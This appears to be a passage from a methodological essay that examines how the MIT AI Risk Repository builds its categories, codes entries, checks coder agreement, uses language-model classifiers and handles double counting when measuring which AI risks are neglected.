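Reviewers could instead count the words or pages that each author gives to a risk. This would distinguish a passing mention from a chapter and would not depend on the number of headings. But length is an uncertain sign of importance. A new or technical risk may need several pages of explanation where a familiar one needs a sentence, and journals limit the length of papers. Many passages also discuss two risks together, so reviewers would have to decide how to divide the text between them. The page numbers in the database would help reviewers find the passages, but not measure their length.

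Weighting documents by citations comes closer to measuring what researchers have read, and a taxonomy with a thousand citations has probably shaped the field more than one with five. Slattery and colleagues list the 20 most cited documents, with counts from Google Scholar in November 2025. Toxic content appears in eight of the 20, or 40%. Weighted by citations, its share rises to 59%, while the share for competitive dynamics falls from 15% to 9%. None of the documents that cover AI welfare or multi-agent risks is among the 20, so both risks have a share of zero.

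Much of this change comes from a few papers. Three taxonomies with Weidinger as first author have 31% of the citations in the list. The second most cited document, a 2023 paper by Nah and colleagues on generative AI and ChatGPT, also covers applications, and many people may cite it for reasons unrelated to risk. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, while Hammond and colleagues' report appeared in the same year as the count. Google Scholar did not index seven reports by organizations, so they would get no weight. A citation-weighted count is therefore biased against new subjects, for which a claim of neglect is most interesting.

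Official documents might deserve extra weight because governments can require companies to act on them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to rate each document in AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's dataset of governance documents, against the repository's subdomains. AI welfare and multi-agent risks were again among the five subdomains with the fewest documents. Power centralization and environmental harm were also in the bottom five, although they rank eighth and ninth by document share in the repository. Governance failure, which ranks 18th in the repository, was among the five most covered.

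Some of these differences probably reflect the purpose of the documents. People write laws and policies to improve governance, so these documents naturally discuss it often. The comparison is useful for finding risks that researchers list but governments rarely address. It is less suitable for weighting documents in a single combined count, because someone would have to decide how many academic taxonomies one law should count as, and official documents may take years to include a new risk.

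## Building the categories

Reviewers must choose the columns of a coverage table before they can add extracted entries to it. The repository team built its columns with best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research in which reviewers borrow an existing list of categories and change it until it fits their material.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a published framework that is close to the subject.
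2. Turn it into a list of categories with definitions.
3. Code a sample of the material with that list.
4. Group whatever does not fit by theme, and add, rename, merge or split categories to make room for it.
5. Code more material and repeat until everything relevant has a place.

The main advantage of best-fit framework synthesis is speed, because most of the material usually fits the borrowed categories and only the rest needs slow interpretation. Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013), in *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, tried it on 15 studies of employees' views on workplace programs to help them quit smoking. They needed only six new themes, all about the employer's role or the design of the programs, which general theories of health behavior hardly cover.

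Carroll and colleagues found five relevant publications based on three different theories. They had no evidence for preferring one, so they combined all five, and they judged that any one alone would have given a more limited list. Others have followed this approach. *Assessing the acceptability of technological health innovations in sub-Saharan Africa*, for example, combines the frameworks from its literature search with two found in other ways. The repository team cites Carroll's paper but started each of its coding schemes from one taxonomy.

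The choice of starting point matters because people get attached to it. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, welcomed the method as practical for urgent policy questions. But she warned that reviewers who have invested heavily in an initial model may unknowingly neglect evidence that fundamentally challenges it. She suggested spending more time on the initial model and consulting a wider range of literature and people.

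### From Weidinger's list to 24 subdomains

The team chose Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy as the basis of the Domain Taxonomy because it was among the most cited in the collection, was one of the most comprehensive, and had gone through several published versions. The supplement to the 2026 paper describes three rounds of changes, all based on the 777 entries of the first version. One author did the coding in every round and discussed the results with others.

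| Stage | Entries coded | Subcategories afterward | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy | | 20 | |
| Round 1 | 100 | 24 | Added technical failures, security, races between developers and governance failure; merged two privacy risks |
| Round 2 | 100 | 22 | Removed the separate category for autonomous weapons; merged misrepresentation into discrimination |
| Round 3 | 577 | 23 | Split misaligned goals from dangerous capabilities |
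| April 2025 version | | 24 | Added multi-agent risks |

In the first round, some risks did not fit the taxonomy, which had been written for language models. The most common were failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and problems with competition or governance. The team created a seventh domain for the technical failures and put the other new categories in existing domains.

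In the second round, the team changed the labels to also cover AI systems that do more than produce text. According to the supplement, which calls AI welfare a "minor theme", the team added the subject at this point and put it in the safety domain because "safety" can include protecting AI systems from humans. But the list from the end of the first round already includes a category called "AI sentience and rights", so it is unclear exactly when the team decided to add the subject.

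The last 577 entries added no new subject and only split an existing one. The list may already have been complete, since 200 entries are enough to reveal any common theme, but they can easily miss a rare one. If a subject had three entries among the 777, a random sample of 200 would have a 41% chance of missing all three. The subject would then first appear in the third round, when the coder already had 22 categories and could probably find one that fitted roughly. Dixon-Woods's warning applies most strongly at this stage. A second coder who proposed new themes independently, as both reviewers did in the smoking study, would have been a useful check.

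### The Causal Taxonomy

The Causal Taxonomy went through a similar process. The team began with Yampolskiy's taxonomy because it was highly cited, simple and well defined. They first split his "cause" variable into whether the danger came from inside or outside the AI system and whether anyone intended it. Three authors tried this version and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. They replaced "cause" with the actor responsible.

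In the second round, the team reduced each variable to three values. Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One objected that using the word "actor" confuses tools with agents, since people use guns to kill but a gun is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity".

Merging values made the scheme easier to use but hid some information about when risks arise. Early drafts had separate values for risks that arise both before and after deployment and for risks with no clear timing. The final scheme puts both under "other", which contains 25% of the coded entries. An entry about the electricity needed to train and run a model, for instance, counts as "other" even though training comes before deployment. The published figure for risks before deployment is 13%, but the share that arise at least partly before deployment could be from 13% to 38%. Slattery and colleagues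 suggest that the low figure may deserve attention. With the original values, readers could have seen how many risks that arise partly before deployment it leaves out.

### How splitting and merging change the gaps

The effect on document shares follows a simple rule. If two categories have document shares of *a* and *b*, and *c* is the percentage of documents that cover both, then:

Share of the merged category = *a* + *b* − *c*

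A broad category's share of the documents is at least as large as the share of any narrower category merged into it or split from it. A more detailed scheme will therefore tend to show more rare categories, even if the documents stay the same.

In the third round, for example, the team split its category for AI systems that pursue their own goals, separating the behavior of such systems from abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or hacking. In the final table, 35 of the 72 documents cover misaligned goals and 19 cover dangerous capabilities. Seventeen cover both, so 35 + 19 − 17 = 37 documents, or 51%, cover at least one.

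The next table gives the same calculation for three other pairs. The team did not consider these mergers, but at least the first two are defensible.

| Categories | Separate document shares | Merged document share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned goals; dangerous capabilities | 49% and 26% | 51% |
| Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | 63% and 16% | 63% |
| Misaligned goals; multi-agent risks | 49% and 7% | 50% |
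| Governance failure; AI welfare and rights | 27% and 3% | 27% |

Dangerous capabilities ranks 19th of the 24 subdomains and looks somewhat neglected because of the split. Without the split, the combined subdomain would have been among the most widely covered in the same documents. The split is still defensible, because an AI system with bad goals needs a different remedy from one that a criminal could use to hack a power grid.

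In the last row, both documents that cover AI welfare also cover governance failure. If the team had treated AI rights as a question of law and regulation, the governance column would be unchanged, and the repository would lack one of its best-known findings.

Autonomous weapons had their own category after the first round, but the final scheme puts them in a subdomain with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and other means of mass harm. The team acknowledges that autonomous weapons can malfunction like any other AI system, but classifies them as misuse because it thinks most of the risk comes from deliberate decisions by the people who control them.

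That is a sensible reason for choosing the misuse domain, but it doesn't explain why autonomous weapons lost their own column. The combined subdomain appears in 60% of the documents, the second-highest share. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy is marked there, presumably for its item on cyberattack code. A policymaker couldn't tell from the table how many taxonomies mention autonomous weapons, and the answer might be anything from a few documents to more than half.

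### A late category and a missing one

The team added a column for multi-agent risks only in April 2025, after it had coded 56 documents. All five documents marked in that column are among the 18 added to the collection in that version or the next. They make up 28% of the newer documents, while none of the 54 older documents that the team could code has a mark. If the five marks had fallen at random among the 72 documents, the chance of all five falling on newer ones would be less than one in a thousand.

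One explanation is that authors have recently become more interested in the subject, as AI systems that act on their own have spread. Another is that some older documents mention such risks, but their entries are still in the subdomains coders chose before the new column existed. The supplement's account of the Domain Taxonomy ends with the third round and doesn't mention a recheck of older entries. Searching those entries for terms such as "collusion" and "interaction between systems" could settle the question fairly quickly. Until then, 7% is best read as a minimum.

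The coverage table has no column for harm to animals. Coghlan and Parker's paper on that subject is marked only under environmental harm. The definition of that subdomain gives energy use, materials and carbon emissions as examples and does not mention animals.

The table of subdomains would put a tool built to help poachers find rare animals in the same column as a data center's electricity use. The Causal Taxonomy shows some of the distinctions this loses. Coghlan and Parker's paper is marked for every value of the taxonomy's three variables, so its entries include deliberate and accidental harms, caused by people and by AI systems, before and after deployment. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, an article that argues for including animals in codes of AI ethics, distinguishes legal from illegal harms to animals.

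The paper also slightly raises the count for environmental harm, which appears in 27 documents (38%) and would appear in 26 (36%) without it. If harm to animals had its own subdomain and no other document covered it, its share would be 1.4%, half that of AI welfare. It would then be the rarest category in the repository, and Slattery and colleagues might well have named it as a gap. A few other documents may mention animals in passing, but the published marks don't show how many.

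The team seems to have treated these two subjects differently largely because of timing. When it built the scheme, only one of its 43 documents, a 2016 paper with Meek as first author, covered AI welfare, but the team still gave the subject its own category. Coghlan and Parker's paper was also a single document on an unusual subject, but it arrived in December 2024, after the team had declared the scheme complete.

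### Measuring documents with a scheme that grew from one of them

The origin of the Domain Taxonomy also affects how individual documents score. Comparing the successive lists shows that 13 of the 24 subdomains have a clear ancestor in Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy. That taxonomy is marked as covering exactly those 13, which gives it a score of 54%. The score mostly reflects how much of Weidinger's list survived the revisions, so it is a poor measure of how comprehensive the taxonomy is.

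Across the whole collection, the 13 inherited subdomains appear in an average of 42% of documents, against 28% for the 11 that the team added. Leaving out the three papers with Weidinger as first author lowers the first figure only to about 39%. This difference doesn't prove that the starting point biased the count. Weidinger and colleagues probably listed many of the risks that other authors also find most obvious, and the added subdomains include AI welfare and multi-agent risks, which would be rare under most schemes. But the coder could place entries in the inherited subdomains in all three rounds, while the team added a new subdomain only after enough entries had failed to fit the existing ones.

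Some subdomains also have a smaller circularity, because their descriptions draw on documents that are then counted as covering them. The description of multi-agent risks closely follows the report by Hammond and colleagues, including its three types of failure. The description of dangerous capabilities relies in the same way on a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues about testing AI models for extreme risks. A paper that discussed the same dangers in different terms would be harder to match to these descriptions.

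The most direct test would be to start from another taxonomy. If a second team began with the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, it would start with categories for AI races and for accidents inside organizations, and would have to add discrimination and privacy later. After enough rounds, the two schemes might cover almost the same subjects. But the second would probably still divide them differently, with several categories for catastrophic risks and perhaps only one for discrimination, so the rarest categories would also be different.

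### Schemes built from data or from theory

Reviewers can build categories from the data instead of borrowing a list. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 575,000 Reddit posts. A language model extracted short phrases, such as "API token leaks", from a summary of each post and merged similar ones into about 43,000 concepts. It then organized the 20,000 most common concepts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The model did this without access to any existing taxonomy.

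Two researchers then compared the result with the repository's 24 subdomains. They judged that the new scheme fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including AI welfare and power centralization. Reddit users had written about the missing subjects, but not often enough for them to get a category. The method replaces the influence of a starting list with a frequency threshold, which excludes the rarely mentioned subjects that a search for coverage gaps is meant to find. The choice of source also affects the categories, as Rowe and colleagues point out. Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and they mostly write about their everyday use of AI.

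The Reddit scheme also has categories that the repository lacks, including one for unfair treatment by the algorithms that manage gig workers and one for grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion. An expert could place the first in the repository's subdomain for job quality and the second under overreliance, which includes emotional dependence. The repository may therefore cover both subjects even though it has no categories named for them.

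Zeng and colleagues also built their categories from the bottom up, but from regulations and company policies. This is a good way to find what institutions already prohibit. However, a hazard that no regulator or company had written about by 2024 could not get a category. In the repository's table, Zeng's taxonomy has no marks in the domain of AI system safety.

A theory of harm can supply categories before anyone has reported a case. *Lions and tigers and AI, oh my* (Tait, 2026) adapts the Five Freedoms, a standard list of what animals need for their welfare, to AI systems that might be conscious. A theory like this can reveal a hazard that every existing document has missed, but it can also increase the number of gaps. If the repository replaced its AI welfare subdomain with five freedoms, and only the same two documents mentioned the subject, it would have up to five columns with shares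 of 3% or less instead of one.

The Causal Taxonomy has some of the same advantage, because its 27 combinations exist whether or not anyone has described a risk that fits them. Seven combinations each contain less than 2% of the risks, and six of those seven concern the period before deployment. The Domain Taxonomy can't reveal unexplored areas in this way, because each of its columns began with an entry from a document.

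### Criticism of the categories and the team's reasons

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for people who audit AI systems, describes the repository as the most comprehensive recent effort of its kind. It argues that this breadth limits the repository's operational use, because the repository doesn't show how to measure any particular risk, but acknowledges that it was not meant to. The criticism is fair for auditors, because a category such as "lack of capability or robustness" covers everything from a programming error to poor moral reasoning, and no single test could examine all of it. The category's 56% share of documents is hard to interpret for the same reason.

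In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) raise a more fundamental objection to risk taxonomies, using the repository as one example. They argue that no taxonomy is neutral, because institutions with their own incentives build taxonomies for a purpose, and the vocabulary influences which harms people notice and where they look for solutions. They are especially concerned that technical language pushes aside questions of rights, accountability and remedies for the people harmed.

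The repository's columns partly support this objection. Six of the 24 subdomains are in the domain of AI system safety, while a single subdomain, governance failure, covers weak regulation, unclear legal liability and victims who have no way to seek redress. A taxonomy with a detailed chapter on each of the three would get only one mark. The Reddit scheme has a separate subcategory for people who can't appeal an automated decision or reach a human. But socioeconomic and environmental harm also has six subdomains, so the repository covers more than technical faults.

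Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that an existing framework acts as a "lens" that may not match the outlook of the documents. They accepted this because starting from a framework produces a coherent scheme faster than building one from every individual risk, and they tried to limit the effect by coding each author's exact wording. They built separate schemes for causes and harms because taxonomies of causes were too broad to identify specific harms, and taxonomies of harms had no place for statements about how a danger arises.

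These reasons justify the method for the team's main purpose, giving people a common vocabulary and a way to find risks in a large database. This requires familiar headings of convenient size. Measuring neglect is more demanding because the size of each heading affects the result.

### Tests of a good scheme

A scheme for measuring coverage gaps should state what makes two risks different enough for separate columns. One possible rule requires different victims, different causes or different remedies. Under that rule, harm to animals and harm to AI systems would each have a column, and autonomous weapons would probably be separate from computer viruses. Researchers should also publish the shares at two levels of detail, and again after the most plausible mergers, so that readers can see which gaps depend on how the categories are divided.

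Definitions should exist before the main coding starts. Carroll and colleagues wrote one for each theme because their earlier experience suggested that reviewers would otherwise interpret the same theme name differently. In the Reddit study, each subcategory's description covers how the harm happens, how it affects people, and what separates the subcategory from neighboring categories. The repository team could use Weidinger's descriptions for the categories it inherited, but it wrote short definitions for the full set only after one author had coded all 777 entries.

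The scheme also needs a rule for adding categories. The team's choices don't fit any minimum number of documents. A minimum of one would give harm to animals a column, and a minimum of two would have excluded AI welfare in 2024. Either rule could work if the team applied it consistently. Whenever a category is added, someone should check the older entries for risks that belong in it, and the published table should give the date the column first appeared.

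Finally, the categories should not depend too heavily on any one source. In the smoking study, Carroll and colleagues tested this by removing the three studies with the weakest reporting, and every theme remained. The same check on the repository's 2024 version would have shown that AI welfare depended entirely on Meek's paper, so readers could have seen how little evidence was behind that category. That would not have been a reason to delete it, since a hazard can be serious even if only one author has described it.

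## Coding the entries and checking agreement

Once the columns exist, a coder has to place every entry in one of them. One doubtful decision can greatly change the measured coverage of a rare category. AI welfare appears in only two documents, so moving one document's AI welfare entries to another column would halve the category's document share.

### How the team assigns an entry

Three members of the repository team coded the entries, with one person responsible for each. Slattery and colleagues report that the coder discussed entries with the team "where relevant". Discussion helps with entries the coder finds difficult, but it doesn't catch mistakes the coder makes confidently.

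The coder had to follow the author's wording rather than guess what the author meant. In one entry, the author warns that the complicated software used to build language models could expose the models to threats. Most readers would probably think of human hackers, but the author doesn't mention who would exploit the weakness, so the entry has the value "other" for the entity that causes the risk. The results therefore partly measure how fully authors describe the risks.

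The two coding schemes treat mixed entries differently. In the Causal Taxonomy, coders put an entry that fits two values, such as before and after deployment, under "other", and it counts toward neither value. The Domain Taxonomy has no "other" subdomain, so coders choose the single most relevant subdomain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks, such as AI-generated disinformation, belong in several subdomains.

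### One entry under two rules

Suppose a taxonomy contains this entry: "Political groups use networks of AI agents to spread false election stories, and voters stop trusting the news." The table compares the repository's rule with one that allows several categories.

| Subdomain | Connection to the entry | Single category | Multiple categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Deliberate political deception | 1 | 1 |
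| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Voters lose a shared source of facts | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent risks | AI systems work together to cause harm | 0 | 1 |
| False or misleading information | None, because the subdomain covers accidental falsehoods | 0 | 0 |

Under the single-category rule, the document counts as covering multi-agent risks only if another of its entries is mainly about them. The rule therefore tends to undercount hazards that authors mention as a mechanism or a consequence. If an entry describes developers rushing out a chatbot that gives false medical advice, the coder will probably choose false information over competitive dynamics. Similarly, the coder could put the legal status of AI systems under governance failure instead of AI welfare.

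The multiple-category rule could have a large effect on the document share for pollution of the information ecosystem, which is 16%. In the coverage table by Slattery and colleagues, 12 documents are marked for this category, and ten of those are also marked for disinformation. About 26 more are marked for disinformation but not for pollution. If a quarter of these also describe a loss of shared trust, the rule would raise the share to about 26%.

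If coders can give an entry several labels, a generous coder can find three categories in almost any entry, and few gaps will remain. Other coders may still use only one label when several fit. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) allowed several labels when classifying company statements into the repository's 24 subdomains. In one example, Intel warns that people can manipulate language models into spreading misinformation, phishing emails and other attacks. The language model that coded this sentence labeled it only as fraud, although disinformation would also have been reasonable.

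Saeri and colleagues describe the subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive, while Slattery and colleagues state that they are not. The two papers share five authors, so even people who know the scheme well can describe its boundaries differently. A practical compromise is to record one main category and any secondary ones, then publish each category's share of documents twice, once counting only main categories and once counting both. A category that is rare in both counts is much more likely to be a real gap.

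### "Other" and the pre-deployment finding

Slattery and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on deployed systems could hide threats that arise during development. They cite the shares of entries coded as pre-deployment (13%) and post-deployment (62%), but the 25% coded "other" could raise the pre-deployment share to as much as 38%.

Leaving out the "other" entries gives 13 ÷ 75, or 17%, but this assumes that the unclear entries resemble the clear ones. They probably don't, because "other" is much more common in some subdomains, as the next table shows. Its last column adds "other" to the pre-deployment share.

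| Subdomain | Before deployment | After deployment | Other | Possible share before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 0% | 94% | 6% | 0% to 6% |
| Unfair discrimination | 16% | 61% | 23% | 16% to 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 10% | 45% | 45% | 10% to 55% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 18% | 33% | 48% | 18% to 66% |
| Competitive dynamics | 20% | 25% | 55% | 20% to 75% |

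Fraud almost always happens after release, so its timing is clear. Timing varies much more for dangerous capabilities and for AI systems that pursue their own goals, the subjects that matter most to people who worry about development. For example, an author might write that a system could learn to deceive its developers without saying whether this would happen in training or in use.

Even if every entry with "other" timing concerned only development, pre-deployment risks would make up 38% of the entries and post-deployment risks 62%. The taxonomies therefore do list more risks that arise after deployment, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain. Slattery and colleagues also state that human-caused risks before deployment receive "minimal attention". These make up 5% to 7% of the entries, but another 7% are human-caused risks with "other" timing, so the true figure could be twice as high.

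Pre-deployment risks make up a smaller part of most lists than post-deployment risks do, but about 60% of the documents include at least one, compared with 92% for post-deployment risks. If the pre-deployment category were a subdomain, it would be among the three most widely covered.

For timing, the coder records when the author presents the risk as occurring, which may be long after its cause. For example, a developer might choose biased training data before deployment, and the resulting model might reject job applicants afterward. If the author describes the rejected applicants, the coder will probably mark the entry as post-deployment, even if the only good remedy is to change the training data. A low share of pre-deployment entries is therefore weak evidence that authors ignore what developers do.

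The team could narrow the range by recoding the roughly 370 "other" entries on two questions, whether the risk could arise before deployment and whether it could arise after. An entry could then count toward both periods, and the coder would use "unclear" only when the text gives no indication.

### Coder agreement and Cohen's kappa

Coder agreement is how often two people, working separately, put the same entries in the same categories. The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions on which they agree. This percentage can be misleadingly high for a rare category, because both coders leave nearly every entry out of it.

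Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of entries on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each assigned entries at random but kept the same category totals. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

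Suppose coders A and B each decide which of 1,500 entries concern AI welfare. A marks three entries, B marks five, and two of the entries are the same.

| | B marks it | B leaves it out | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A marks it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A leaves it out | 3 | 1,494 | 1,497 |
| Total | 5 | 1,495 | 1,500 |

They agree on 2 + 1,494 = 1,496 entries, so *p*ₒ is 0.9973, or 99.7%. To find the chance agreement, multiply the proportions that A and B mark, do the same for the proportions they leave out, and add the results:

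*p*ₑ = (3 ÷ 1,500 × 5 ÷ 1,500) + (1,497 ÷ 1,500 × 1,495 ÷ 1,500) = 0.9947

κ = (0.9973 − 0.9947) ÷ (1 − 0.9947) ≈ 0.50, using unrounded values

The coders disagree about four of the six entries that either of them marked, which barely shows in the 99.7% agreement figure. Kappa is also unstable when so few entries are marked. With each coder's total unchanged, one more shared entry would raise kappa to 0.75, and one fewer would lower it to 0.25.

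The disagreement can affect the coverage table. If A's three entries come from two documents, A reports a document share of 3%. If B's five entries come from five documents, B reports 7%, the repository's current figure for multi-agent risks.

These numbers are realistic for AI welfare. In Slattery and colleagues' breakdown of AI welfare entries by cause, every percentage is a multiple of one third, such as 67% human-caused and 33% AI-caused, so the subdomain probably has just three entries. Two coders could disagree on every one and still have a high kappa across all 24 subdomains by agreeing on hundreds of entries about discrimination, privacy and misuse.

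### What the team tested

Slattery and colleagues give no figure for how well coders agreed on categories. They acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether independent users can classify new risks reliably, and they recommend a study with coders from outside the team. Without such a study, we don't know how many entries other coders would put in a different category.

The paper does report 91% agreement at an earlier stage, but that figure measures whether two screeners would keep the same records for the review. It does not measure whether they would put a risk in the same subdomain.

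Even as a measure of screening, 91% agreement (21 of 23 records) is hard to interpret without knowing how many records each person kept. If both screeners kept the same 10 records, rejected the same 11, and each kept a different one of the other two, kappa would be about 0.83. If they instead rejected the same 21 and split the other two the same way, kappa would be slightly below zero.

### Language models as coders

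Language models can code thousands of entries cheaply, and researchers connected to the repository already use them on related material. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the repository's categories to reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. A system run by Arcola AI gives the raw reports to a language model, which assigns each incident to a domain and subdomain and rates the severity of the harm. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

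MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of this classifier. Two reviewers separately classified ten incidents under five schemes, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each decision. The MIT team compared eight models with these final labels, using the reviewers' agreement before discussion as a baseline.

| Scheme | Agreement between the two reviewers | Models compared with that baseline |
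| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of harm | Weighted kappa of 0.31 | Several reached or exceeded it |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | Weighted kappa of 0.56 | Four of eight did worse than chance |
| Causal Taxonomy | Measured by exact matches | All exceeded it |
| Seven domains | Measured by exact matches | Most were close to it |
| 24 subdomains | Measured by exact matches | The leading models were just below it |

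Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements on an ordered scale, such as 2 instead of 3, less than large ones. The reviewers' own score of 0.31 for severity is low, so a model could match it without being very reliable.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the test, propose five clarifications to the instructions for the EU AI Act scheme. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the baseline on all five schemes. But the team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to measure the improvement, so the result may not hold for new incidents. MIT plans a larger study and will reserve some incidents for later checks.

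The baseline is also easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose the reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting one reviewer's original answer. On average, a reviewer's first answers then match the final labels on eight incidents, so a model that matches them on six would equal the baseline but do worse than the average reviewer.

The pilot used ten incidents, one from each domain and three more from the most common domains. Ten incidents can cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains, so at least 14 had no example. This selection is a sensible way to test typical cases but reveals very little about rare ones. As MIT points out, one changed answer also moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points.

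The tracker's public pages use slightly more confident wording. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* says the classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. It adds that some errors probably remain and that users should treat patterns as indicative. This is a reasonable description of the pilot results for common categories, but there is not yet enough evidence to extend it to AI welfare or multi-agent risks.

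Saeri and colleagues ran a larger test in their study of 200 companies. GPT-5.2 read 7,085 passages from company documents, decided whether each acknowledged an AI risk, and assigned one or more subdomains. To check the model's coding, human coders independently classified a random sample of 500 passages. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two people.

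For the specific risks, they measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of different labels they use between them. If one coder chooses discrimination and fraud and the other chooses only fraud, the similarity is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. Average similarity ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two people. The model therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, and this comparison was much fairer than the pilot's.

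Saeri and colleagues balanced their sample by whether a passage contained any risk, not by which risk it contained. If a risk appeared in one passage in 500, a random sample of 500 would miss it about 37% of the time. A human reviewer also checked the model's classifications for each company, which should remove many false labels but is less likely to find risks that the model missed.

The choice of model can also affect the result. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used five models to compare pairs of AI safety documents on 15 kinds of activity. Scores varied between models, especially for some pairs and activities, and differed from those of human experts. The evidence is limited because only three people checked two pairs of documents and all the instructions were in Japanese. But a coverage gap that appears with one model and not another needs a human check.

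### Automatic mapping between taxonomies

Software can also match the risks in one taxonomy directly to those in another. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy and a set of tools that link it to others, including the MIT repository. The links help companies that have already sorted their AI systems under one taxonomy and want to use another.

Linked risks are not always the same. IBM's atlas links "hallucination", when a model produces false statements, to "confabulation", the name for the same risk in a framework from the US standards agency NIST. But the atlas also links hallucination to "overreliance", when people trust a system too much, in a list from the software security group OWASP. The repository puts false information and overreliance in different domains. If a researcher counted every link as coverage, they would record a taxonomy that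 mentions only false statements as covering overreliance too.

IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* offers two automatic mapping methods. One compares numerical representations of the risks' meanings, and the other uses a language model to judge whether two risks might be related. IBM labels automatic mapping experimental and calls human verification essential. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, describe a version with nine taxonomies, in which a language model suggests the risks of a planned AI system and users review its suggestions. The paper reports no agreement figures.

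Automatic matching could easily hide a coverage gap. A search for the most similar risk will always return something unless it has a minimum score, so it might match the suffering of AI systems to emotional harm among their users. IBM stores its links in a standard format called SSSOM. According to SSSOM's *Getting started*, each link can include a justification, such as a person's judgment or a similarity score above a threshold. Researchers could then count only links that a person has confirmed.

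### Checking rare categories

When a category is rare, most of the entries that even a very accurate coder assigns to it can be wrong. Suppose three of 1,500 entries concern AI welfare, and a model correctly excludes 99.5% of the others. It will still add about seven false entries, more than twice the true number. If these come from seven documents not already counted as covering AI welfare, the share of documents covering it rises from 3% to 12.5%, and the gap seems much smaller. Missing the three real entries would make the gap seem larger but hardly change the model's overall accuracy.

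A random check won't reliably find either problem. Even if two people recoded a random third of the database, there would be a 30% chance that their sample included none of the three AI welfare entries.

It is better to check the entries where mistakes are likely. Two people should read every entry that any coder, human or model, has placed in the rare category, along with entries from neighboring subdomains. For multi-agent risks, these would include security, robustness and competitive dynamics. Researchers can also mix in known examples of the category from specialist papers outside the collection and see how many the coder finds. The examples should vary in wording, because a model might recognize "AI welfare" but miss a discussion of whether deleting a digital mind is wrong.

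The results should include separate counts of correct, false and missed entries for each rare category, since a single average would hide how accurately those categories were coded. Newer models may do better than those in the 2026 tests, but researchers will need the same counts to tell.

Two people could also code the whole database. At one minute per entry, the 1,506 entries in the Domain Taxonomy would take each person about 25 hours. The team's screeners had already read more than twice that many titles and abstracts to choose the documents.

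## Removing double counting

The count can be misleading even if every entry is in the right subdomain, because some entries repeat others. A repeated entry adds as much to the totals as a new one, but it doesn't show that another author thought of the risk. The table lists four ways entries can repeat one another in the MIT repository.

| Form of double counting | Example | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
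| A category and its subcategories, all entered from one document | Weidinger's heading for misinformation and the two risks beneath it, if an extractor enters all three | Mainly entry share |
| Successive versions of one taxonomy | The 2024 and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report, by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Both |
| Different documents by one group | Two papers on AI governance, from 2020 and 2022, with Wirtz as first author | Both |
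| Reviews that repeat taxonomies also counted directly | Any systematic review in the collection that draws on another of the 74 documents | Both |

### Headings and the risks beneath them

Counting a heading as well as the risks under it adds 50% to a subject's entries if the heading covers two risks, but only 10% if it covers ten. Double counting therefore gives the largest percentage increase to the subjects that authors divide into the fewest risks. Reviewers can avoid this by counting only the lowest level of each taxonomy, plus any heading that describes something the risks beneath it leave out.

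Double counting usually doesn't affect the document share, because a document counts only once per subdomain, however many entries it has there. But a coder may put a broad heading about misuse under disinformation when all the risks beneath it concern fraud and weapons. The document is then counted as covering disinformation, which its author may never have discussed.

Other repeats are harder to identify. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* notes that the repository lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" side by side. These could be three stages of one problem, in which a uniform team chooses unrepresentative data and the system then treats people unfairly. Deleting two of them would lose information, since each stage has its own remedy. The paper also notes that equivalent concepts from different documents remain separate entries, which it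 describes as a tradeoff for comprehensiveness rather than a flaw.

### Document families

Documents that share most of their categories form a family. The next table compares seven pairs of documents, using the marks in Slattery and colleagues' coverage table.

| Pair of documents | Subdomains covered by each | Subdomains in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weidinger 2021 and 2022 | 13 and 13 | at least 12 |
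| Weidinger 2022 and 2023 | 13 and 15 | 13 |
| International AI Safety Report 2024 and 2025 | 11 and 11 | 10 |
| Wirtz 2020 and 2022 | 7 and 14 | 7 |
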